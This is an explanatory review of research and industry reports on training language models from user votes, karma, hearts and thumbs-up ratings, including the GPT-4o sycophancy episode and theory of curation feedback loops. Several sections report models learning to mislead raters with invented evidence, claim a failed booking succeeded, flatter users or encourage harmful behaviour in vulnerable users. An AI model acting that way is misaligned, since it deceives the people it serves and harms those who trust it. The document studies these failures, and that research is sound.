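Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each Stack Exchange answer a score:

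score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number

They added 1 to an answer's score if the person who asked the question had accepted it, and gave answers with a negative total a score of −1. Then they picked two answers to the same question with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better.

The logarithm removes small leads between popular answers. Answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both score 7, so they never form a pair, while answers with 1 and 3 upvotes score 1 and 2, so they can form one. This is useful because a 20% lead in votes could easily come from a better position on the page.

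For Reddit, Askell and colleagues paired comment threads that differed only in the last comment, and labelled the thread with the more upvoted last comment as better. This favours earlier comments, which have longer to collect votes. The final collection had 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism.

The reward model was first trained on these inexpensive pairs, then on a small set of examples for its actual task. The tasks included judging summaries, completing everyday scenarios and answering ethical questions. With only 500 pairs for the final task, the initial training significantly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller.

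Training a model to rank texts by votes seems to have been less useful than training it to tell good from bad. When Askell and colleagues trained the model to label each text "good" or "bad" instead of ranking the pair, accuracy on the final tasks was about 5 points higher with 500 pairs and 2 points higher with 5,000. They suggest that a model trained on one site's ranking has to unlearn it for a different task.

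Training a model only to prefer the text with more votes usually made it perform worse than skipping that training. The training helped consistently when the model also learned to predict the higher-voted text word by word. Askell and colleagues suspect that without this second task, the model relies on trivial features, such as length.

### A rule to correct for time

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 preferences from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. It corrects for time by including a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score.

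Suppose someone asks how to stop rice from sticking. A comment posted at 9 a.m. ends with 40 points, and another posted at noon ends with 60. SHP labels the noon comment as better because it scored higher despite having three fewer hours to collect votes. If the scores were reversed, SHP would leave the pair out, because the morning comment's lead might only reflect its extra three hours.

The noon comment may have had more readers despite being posted later if an early downvote pushed the morning comment down the page, as Glenski and Weninger's experiment suggests can happen.

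The rule also adds a bias. Because the later comment in a pair is always labelled the better one, an excellent first reply can appear in the dataset only as the worse one. If later comments tend to differ in some other way, such as by responding to earlier mistakes, a reward model may learn to favour that too.

The rule gives a reason to trust which comment won, but not the margin. *VPO* (2024) uses both comments' vote totals to set how strongly a model should prefer the winner, but the margin also depends on a comment's position on the page. SHP is still in use. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) trains models on part of it and on Stack Exchange votes.

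Correcting for exposure doesn't change what people vote for. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) took 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 Reddit forums and had GPT-4o name up to three qualities that might explain each comment's success. Humour appeared in all 80 forums in 2016 and in all but a legal advice forum in 2022. Accuracy appeared in between 20 and 60 forums in 2022.

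GPT-4o labelled only successful comments, so the study can't show that jokes get more votes than other comments. GPT-4o may also detect jokes more easily than correct facts. Still, the result suggests that a reward model trained on karma may learn more about humour than about accuracy.

### A reward model trained on karma

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model to predict whether Reddit comments would succeed, then used it to tune other models. Their data had about 400,000 comments from 14,000 Reddit forums. A comment counted as successful if it earned at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. The reward model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, predicted success correctly 71% of the time.

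Scott and Roberts then used its predictions as the reward for training six language models. They trained one version of each model on ordinary chat prompts, with no Reddit text, and another on Reddit conversations. Higher scores in the table are better, which for truthfulness means closer to zero.

| Model | Humour, before | Humour, chat prompts | Humour, Reddit | Truthfulness, before | Truthfulness, chat prompts | Truthfulness, Reddit |
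|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.527 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.535 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.516 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.515 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

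Humour recognition rose for every model, but the highest score was only 0.535. If half the items are jokes, as is usual in this test, guessing would score 0.5, so even the best model did only slightly better than chance.

Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness built around common misconceptions, fell for all six models trained on chat prompts. False claims in Reddit text can't explain the drop, because these models weren't trained on that text. Scott and Roberts conclude that karma itself rewards people for being less strict about facts.

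The fall in truthfulness scores may have other explanations. The scores look like log-probabilities, which measure how likely a model is to produce a particular answer. If they are, a change in writing style could lower them without making the model less accurate. Scott and Roberts also didn't train the same models with a reward unrelated to karma, which would have shown how much of the fall came from the training method itself.

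The researchers checked whether the models had simply lost knowledge during training. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by no more than one percentage point after training on chat prompts. This is evidence that the Falcon and Llama models lost little knowledge. The Pythia models scored no better than guessing even before training, so the test couldn't detect much loss in them.

The abstract reports that factuality fell in every condition, but the scores of the three Pythia models rose after training on Reddit conversations. Two of them ended with nearly the same score, −5.435 and −5.436, although one has about 14 times as many parameters as the other. That may point to a problem with the measurement.

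Scott and Roberts built a second reward model whose input also included each comment's forum and posting time. It predicted karma better, ranking a successful comment above an unsuccessful one 77% of the time, compared with 75% for the first model. They used it to tune two of the models on chat prompts.

| Model and measure | Before training | Reward model without forum and time | Reward model with forum and time |
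|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B, humour (higher is better) | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Falcon 1B, toxic language (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Falcon 1B, agreeing with the user (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |
| Pythia 1B, humour (higher is better) | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Pythia 1B, toxic language (lower is better) | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
| Pythia 1B, agreeing with the user (lower is better) | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

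Training with the reward model that better predicted karma left Falcon worse on all three measures than before training. Scott and Roberts' explanation is that the reward model could use the forum and the time to help predict a comment's score without judging the comment itself, so it learned less about what makes a reply good. The results for Pythia are mixed, and a negative score for toxic language is hard to interpret.

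All these models are very small by the standards of 2026, and no humans judged their answers. *KARMA* is therefore better evidence about what karma contains than about how training on it would affect a leading chatbot.

### More convincing, but not more correct

Training on upvotes can also make answers longer and worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes had this effect. Readers can notice padding, but Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether training could also produce errors that readers don't notice.

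Researchers gave Llama 2 7B questions about long passages, each with two possible answers, and asked it to choose one and argue for it. They trained one version with a reward model based on Arena votes, and another with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They also trained a model to write programs. Because too few human ratings of programs were available, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the checks that raters ran.

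Paid raters then judged answers that the models gave before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes and access to the passage for each reading question, and ten minutes for each program. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in answers raters approved | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
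|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the second reading experiment, the raters did worse than chance. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

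The trained reading models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that raters tried.

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll later found a serious problem with this experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the reading questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the passage. The model couldn't learn to find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether an answer was right, so training could reward only persuasive arguments.

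A rerun of the reading experiment that used general human preferences included the full passages, a newer Llama model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the new model but shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the improvement came from giving both models the full passages.

The rerun covered only one of the three experiments and had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether raters would still have accepted more of the remaining wrong answers. In the programming experiment, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but nobody has rerun it with the full text. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, saying that raters often lack the time to read everything.

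The raters in the original study did make errors, but the study is weak evidence that ordinary preference training causes them. Together, the study and the rerun suggest that the result depends on whether the reward model can check the answer. A person voting on an answer about an unfamiliar subject has much the same problem as the reward model that was not given the passage.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

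El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write for audiences that could not check what they read. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people with different backgrounds, who each compared two messages, commented on them and chose one without seeing the source material.

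El and Zou trained the models to imitate the messages that most of the audience chose. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. The table gives the second method's results on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. They used GPT-4o to check each message against its source for false or misleading content.

| Task | Model | Choices won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims |
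|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The clearest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with false claims rose from about 17 to 49. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model's post gave 80. Llama's posts, however, became more popular and more accurate.

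In the sales task, misleading pitches rose by only three or four out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The abstract reports this as a 14.0% relative rise in deceptive marketing, which makes it look larger, and pairs it with a 6.3% increase in sales that came from the other training method. With that method, misleading pitches rose by only 5.7%.

The share of campaign messages that were populist also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. El and Zou count populism as a harm because it can oversimplify issues and set groups against each other. But populist messages aren't necessarily false, and some voters may sincerely prefer them.

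El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and where they lived instead of by a biography. The trained models again became more popular. Misleading sales pitches and populism again rose on average, but false claims in campaign messages didn't, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The side effects therefore depended partly on how the researchers described the audience.

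### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users give a thumbs-up to answers that harm them. In repeated rounds, they had Llama 3 8B talk with simulated users, then trained it on the conversations that had received especially positive or negative ratings.

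In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted encouragement.

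Even when only 2% of the people in the second setting rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the other 98% suitable advice. The result held when the researchers removed hints that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because those tests rarely resembled the conversations in which it behaved badly.

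The larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. But Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward it, so the experiments show that training on such feedback can produce harmful behaviour, but they don't measure how often real people give such feedback.

Simulated audiences have other limits. One language model simulated all 20 people in El and Zou's audience, so they probably shared many of its blind spots. Real customers can look up a product, return it or warn others, and a company that trained on their later complaints might get a more honest model. Real people may also be more trusting than simulated ones, or come to rely on a chatbot over months.

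In El and Zou's one test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The simulation's figure was 55.9%, so the simulated audience predicted people's overall preference. The test didn't measure whether people noticed false claims or regretted a purchase. Evidence of how real users' ratings affect a chatbot has to come from deployed systems, such as the version of GPT-4o that became too flattering in 2025.

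### When preference training helps, and what limits the harm

Preference training can also make models more useful. Askell and colleagues cite earlier work in which human feedback greatly improved models' summaries of short articles, where a reader can check the summary against the text. In the rerun of the reading experiment, a reward based on general preferences made answers more accurate once both models had the passage. In *KARMA*, training on chat prompts reduced toxic language in five of the six models, even though the reward came from Reddit.

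Removing the source of the conflict worked better than trying to filter out its effects. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correct answers, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled raters far less often. This method works only for tasks with an answer key. The choice of training prompts also mattered in *KARMA*, where toxic language rose in three of the six models trained on Reddit conversations.

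Companies can also refuse to support some kinds of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini for the election task, OpenAI's service rejected the job. They found no comparable barrier for the sales or social media tasks.

Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful advice. But they improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

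Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training worked better, but not reliably. In the booking experiment, the filter removed conversations in which the chatbot lied about a ticket. The chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to persuade people that they didn't want to travel.

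## Reports from deployed chatbots trained on user ratings

Companies that run chatbots can see how millions of people react to each new version, and some have trained their models on those reactions. In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a milder example in their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing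 instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

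A signal can lose influence when its share of the weight falls, even if nobody removes it. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.86 to 0.66. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing them with users of the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back each day. OpenAI's automated tests looked good too, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.

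Some of the staff who test each model by hand said this one felt slightly off. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the model was too eager to keep the conversation going and validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

Users began complaining publicly almost immediately. Their complaints don't prove that most users disliked the update, because people who complain online may be no more typical than those who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users may also enjoy a compliment in one reply but find compliments irritating by the twentieth, which a rating of a single reply wouldn't record.

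OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Doing so should help with flattery that people tire of, but not with bad advice that they never recognise as bad.

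### How much of the cause OpenAI established

OpenAI knows from its own records that it added the new signal, that the A/B test was favourable and that some testers had doubts. Its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is less certain. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Training the same model without the new signal would have helped test this explanation, but OpenAI published no such comparison.

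Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But they report that the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Altman wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying".

The signal added in April can't have caused flattery that was already there in March. User ratings may still have contributed to that flattery, because OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it shapes its models.

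### Training for hearts at Meta

Meta published a test that isolates the effect of a reward based on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart, or "love", reaction that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week.

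Users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, including enough extra replies with hearts to raise their share to 10%. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in how much weight this reward model had alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

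| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain at the highest weight is well established. The 9.7% gain at the lower weight is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many.

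People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes in answer to a greeting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score from Han and colleagues' reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But the model was bad at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers considered it useful only for tone.

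The helpfulness score came from another reward model, which Meta had trained on paid annotators' choices between answers, so the fall in helpfulness is not quite an independent check. The test shows that users who give hearts and paid annotators favor different things, but it does not measure how many more answers were wrong.

### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, had already tried using users' behaviour instead of their ratings. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) described a system that added a small reward model to an unchanged chatbot. The chatbot wrote several replies, usually four, and the reward model picked the one most likely to keep the user engaged.

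Using the reward model made conversations up to 70% longer. A separate test followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models that predicted different things.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
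| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%. The two measures of engagement ranked the methods differently, since predicting whether people would continue gave the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, the share of people who come back.

Neither conversation length nor the rate at which users return measures whether people benefited. A conversation may be long because the user enjoys it, because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding the request, or because the user is lonely and finds it hard to stop. Someone who gets good advice in two minutes and never needs to return counts as a failure on both measures.

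Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study can't show whether the heavy use or the poor outcomes came first, since people who are already unhappy may use a chatbot more.

### When agreement looks like recovery

The makers of Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, argue that retention is worth measuring because people have to come back to benefit. They also cite evidence that people who use Ash more tend to improve more on a depression questionnaire, although people who are improving may be more willing to keep using it.

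Zhu, Cahn and colleagues trained a model on real users' behaviour to predict 39 signals, such as whether someone will agree, complain, gain an insight or return days later (*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, 2026). They first used it to choose replies in simulated conversations. When they chose replies only by how likely the user was to agree, predicted retention rose 95% as much as it did with a broader mix of signals.

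Rewarding agreement and similar signals also reduced signs of distress in the simulated users. But these users were writing shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that they were disclosing less, not feeling better. A company that tracked only retention and expressions of distress could have mistaken this for successful therapy.

Zhu and colleagues instead trained the chatbot they released on a mix of signals chosen to avoid such effects. In a live A/B test, the chatbot significantly improved long-term retention and signs of progress, such as users gaining insights. Those signs come from users' messages, so they aren't a clinical measure of recovery.

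### How ratings enter training now

Meta has since become more cautious about training directly on users' reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but found these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward.

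People often don't rate a clarifying question but do rate the answer that follows, so a model trained on thumbs-up clicks would favour long answers over asking what the person meant. People also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The share of positive ratings also differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model can predict a rating from the type of conversation without evaluating the reply.

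Meta still uses user ratings to train its chatbot, but the main reward comes from trained annotators, who compare replies by how engaging they are. Meta generates several replies to a prompt, ranks them partly by predicted thumbs-up clicks and continued conversation, and trains the chatbot on the highest-ranked ones.

That reward can fail too. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user prompts, the highest figure for any release, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot is exploiting errors in the reward model.

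OpenAI's more recent statements are vaguer and don't establish that thumbs-up clicks are still a training reward. Fortune (2026) reports that the company took some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* cites a Wall Street Journal report on a memo in which Altman asked staff to make "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LMArena's. A company can also respond to feedback by adding a setting instead of training on it, and OpenAI did give users control over the chatbot's warmth.

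### What a rare click can tell a developer

Ratings are scarce and often lopsided. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings did not clearly change conversation length, while one that predicted ratings of at least three stars increased it by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies mattered more than seeking top ratings.

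A complaint can be useful even when it gives no details. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers introduced errors into answers and asked language models to improve them. Telling a model only that a problem existed, which is roughly what a thumbs-down does, let it fix about 3% to 10% more cases than giving it no feedback. Describing the problem raised the gain to 6% to 17%. Real complaints would help less if some were mistaken.

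Developers can also look for feedback in users' next messages, such as "that's not what I asked". This provides more data but is hard to do reliably. On a set of densely labelled conversations, the detector in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

### What live tests leave out

Meta and Chai randomly assigned real users to different versions of their chatbots, so they can show that a change to the chatbot caused people to react differently. Laboratory studies rarely have enough people to detect a change in something as rare as a heart reaction, or follow them long enough to see who returns.

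Changes in what people ask can make a chatbot look better than it is. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 10% of replies in friendly chats and 2% of replies to factual questions. If a warmer version raises the share of friendly chats from 20% to 40%, the overall rate rises from 3.6% to 5.2%, although no reply has improved. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes this problem and the opposite one, in which a test misses a real improvement because users haven't yet discovered what the new model can do.

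Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, so even a large effect on them would barely change the overall rating. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these signs.

All of these tests compared users of one version of a chatbot with users of another version, and none of the companies reported a comparison with people who didn't use the chatbot. Meta's tests of its AI characters lasted a week each and compared every new version with the one before, so they could miss a harm that built up slowly over many versions.

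Companies also decide what to publish. OpenAI gave no figures from its A/B test of the April update, and it explained the failure only after users had noticed it. These companies profit when people return to their chatbots. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told OpenAI's staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

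## Models and measurements of the loop from votes back to outputs

The live tests at Meta and Chai compared versions of a chatbot over days or weeks. A slower loop runs across generations of models. Users pick the output they like from several that a model offers, and their picks become training data for the next model, which then offers new outputs. Researchers have studied this loop mainly with mathematics and small simulations.

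Parts of this loop already exist. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and a user can choose one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, includes only pictures that users chose to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a theory of what happens when models train repeatedly on data that users have picked, or curated.

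### What repeated picking does to a model

In the theory, a user sees K outputs drawn at random from the model and picks one according to the Bradley–Terry model, extended to more than two options. If r(x) is how much users like output x, then

chance of picking x = e^(r(x)) / (sum of e^r over all K outputs)

The next model learns to reproduce the picks exactly, so its chance of producing x is

p_next(x) = p(x) × H(x)

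H(x) is K times the average chance that x wins against K − 1 other random outputs. It is above 1 for outputs whose average chance of winning is more than 1/K and below 1 for those whose chance is less.

Suppose a model produces only two kinds of output, A and B, and users see random pairs. When a pair has one of each, they pick A 55% of the time. If A's share of outputs is p, both outputs are A in p² of the pairs, and 2p(1 − p) of the pairs are mixed. A's share of the picks is therefore

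p' = p² + 0.55 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.1p(1 − p)

Starting from 50%, A's share rises to 52.5% after one round, 90% after 22 and 99% after about 45. Users' tastes don't change, so those who see both kinds still pick B 45% of the time. But once A's share is 90%, only 18% of pairs contain both kinds.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r measures how much users like an output, rises every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r. Improvement therefore depends on variation in how much users like the outputs, and it reduces that variation. Eventually the model produces only the outputs that users like most among those the first model could produce. If several outputs tie for most liked, the model keeps producing all of them in their original proportions.

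This is good if users prefer A because it is better, but the loop, like RLHF, can also amplify a slight preference for flattery.

The number of options affects the speed. If users chose from a very large number of outputs instead of two, A would reach 90% in 11 rounds. Ferbach and colleagues show that, with that many options, t rounds of picking have the same effect as RLHF with a weight of 1/t on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A company that trains on popular outputs can therefore end up optimising a preference without building a reward model.

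They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an image classifier in place of users. Each round, a model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 that the classifier picked. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the model was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another test, the classifier favoured any image it could identify confidently. The number of images in each class still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Voters who reward answers that are easy to read could similarly make answers on difficult subjects rarer, even if they have nothing against those subjects.

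### How reference data steadies the loop

A developer can slow or stop this by mixing in reference data, which comes from outside the loop. In the two-output example, suppose the reference data is split evenly between A and B. If a fraction c of each round's training data is curated, A's share follows

p' = (1 − c) × 0.5 + c × (p + 0.1p(1 − p))

| Reference data in each round | Where A's share settles |
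|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 52.5% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove two general results for such mixtures when the first model matches the reference data. The average of e^r stays above its starting level, and the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if curated data makes up less than 1/K of the mixture, where K is the number of outputs users choose from. The limit is a half for pairs and a quarter for sets of four images. This limit is cautious, because A's share in the example settles well short of 100% even when 90% of the data is curated. When the researchers made two-thirds of the training data real images, the ten classes stayed roughly even, while the reward rose and then levelled off.

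Keeping old data also helps. The calculation above assumes that each model trains only on the latest picks and reference data. If a developer instead starts with one evenly split batch and adds an equal-sized batch of picks each round, A's share is only about 57% after 22 rounds, compared with 90% when each batch replaces the last. The share keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

Reference data preserves variety whether or not it is valuable. If A is correct and B is wrong, a reference set split evenly between them keeps nearly half the outputs wrong. Reference data also has to come from outside the loop, which is becoming harder to ensure. Ferbach and colleagues cite evidence that LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, already contains AI-generated pictures.

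### If users come to like what they see

The theory so far assumes that tastes stay fixed, but *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets them change. It describes users' tastes and the model's outputs with the same list of features, such as tone or subject. After each round, tastes move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

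In a simplified version, users have no view of their own about A and B and come to like whichever they see more often. When shown one of each, they pick A 50% of the time if A makes up 50% of the outputs, 55% if it makes up 60%, and 60% if it makes up 70%. After eight rounds, A's share rises to 91% if the model starts with 60% A, but falls to 9% if it starts with 40%. The starting mix alone determines which one wins, much as early downloads helped different songs succeed in different Music Lab worlds.

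Wei and colleagues prove that, with curated data alone, any output can take over if it has a large enough head start and users' tastes already lie close to it. The guarantee requires a very large head start, more than seven-eighths of what the model produces if the outputs have no features in common. A smaller head start may be enough, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

With enough reference data, the model and its users provably settle at the same outcome from any starting point. In the simplified version, if half of each round's data is evenly split reference data, both starting mixes are within 2 percentage points of 50% after four rounds.

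The general proof requires far more reference data than that, and the amount depends on how consistently users pick what suits them. If they choose a perfect match over an unrelated output 73% of the time, curated data must make up less than about 0.3% of the training set. If they do so 99.3% of the time, as in the tests, the limit is less than one part in ten billion.

Much less reference data was enough in practice. Wei and colleagues ran 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, using a formula to simulate users' picks. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes and all the data was curated, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90% reference data, the classes stayed close to even in both cases.

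They also tested text, using a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. When it was trained only on curated news texts, more than 90% of its outputs were about sports by the tenth round. But its topics were also uneven when it was trained only on evenly split reference data, so the curation did not cause all of the imbalance.

These were weak tests of the drift in tastes. Users started with a complete preference for one class, and with β set at 0.01, their tastes could move at most 18% of the way towards the model's outputs in 20 rounds. The takeover was therefore mostly the fixed-taste effect that Ferbach and colleagues had already shown. When Wei and colleagues raised β to 0.3, aeroplanes took over more slowly, because the model's initially even mix of outputs weakened users' preference for them.

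The content of the reference data can matter as much as the amount. The researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the images. When half of the data came from outside the loop and was drawn evenly from all ten classes, each of the four fell to between 6% and 8%. When only a third came from outside the loop, but almost all of it was from those four classes, each stayed above 8%. Someone has to decide which outputs to protect, and that decision can't be based on popularity, because the aim is to keep outputs that users don't pick.

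### Malicious picks, and models that learn from each other

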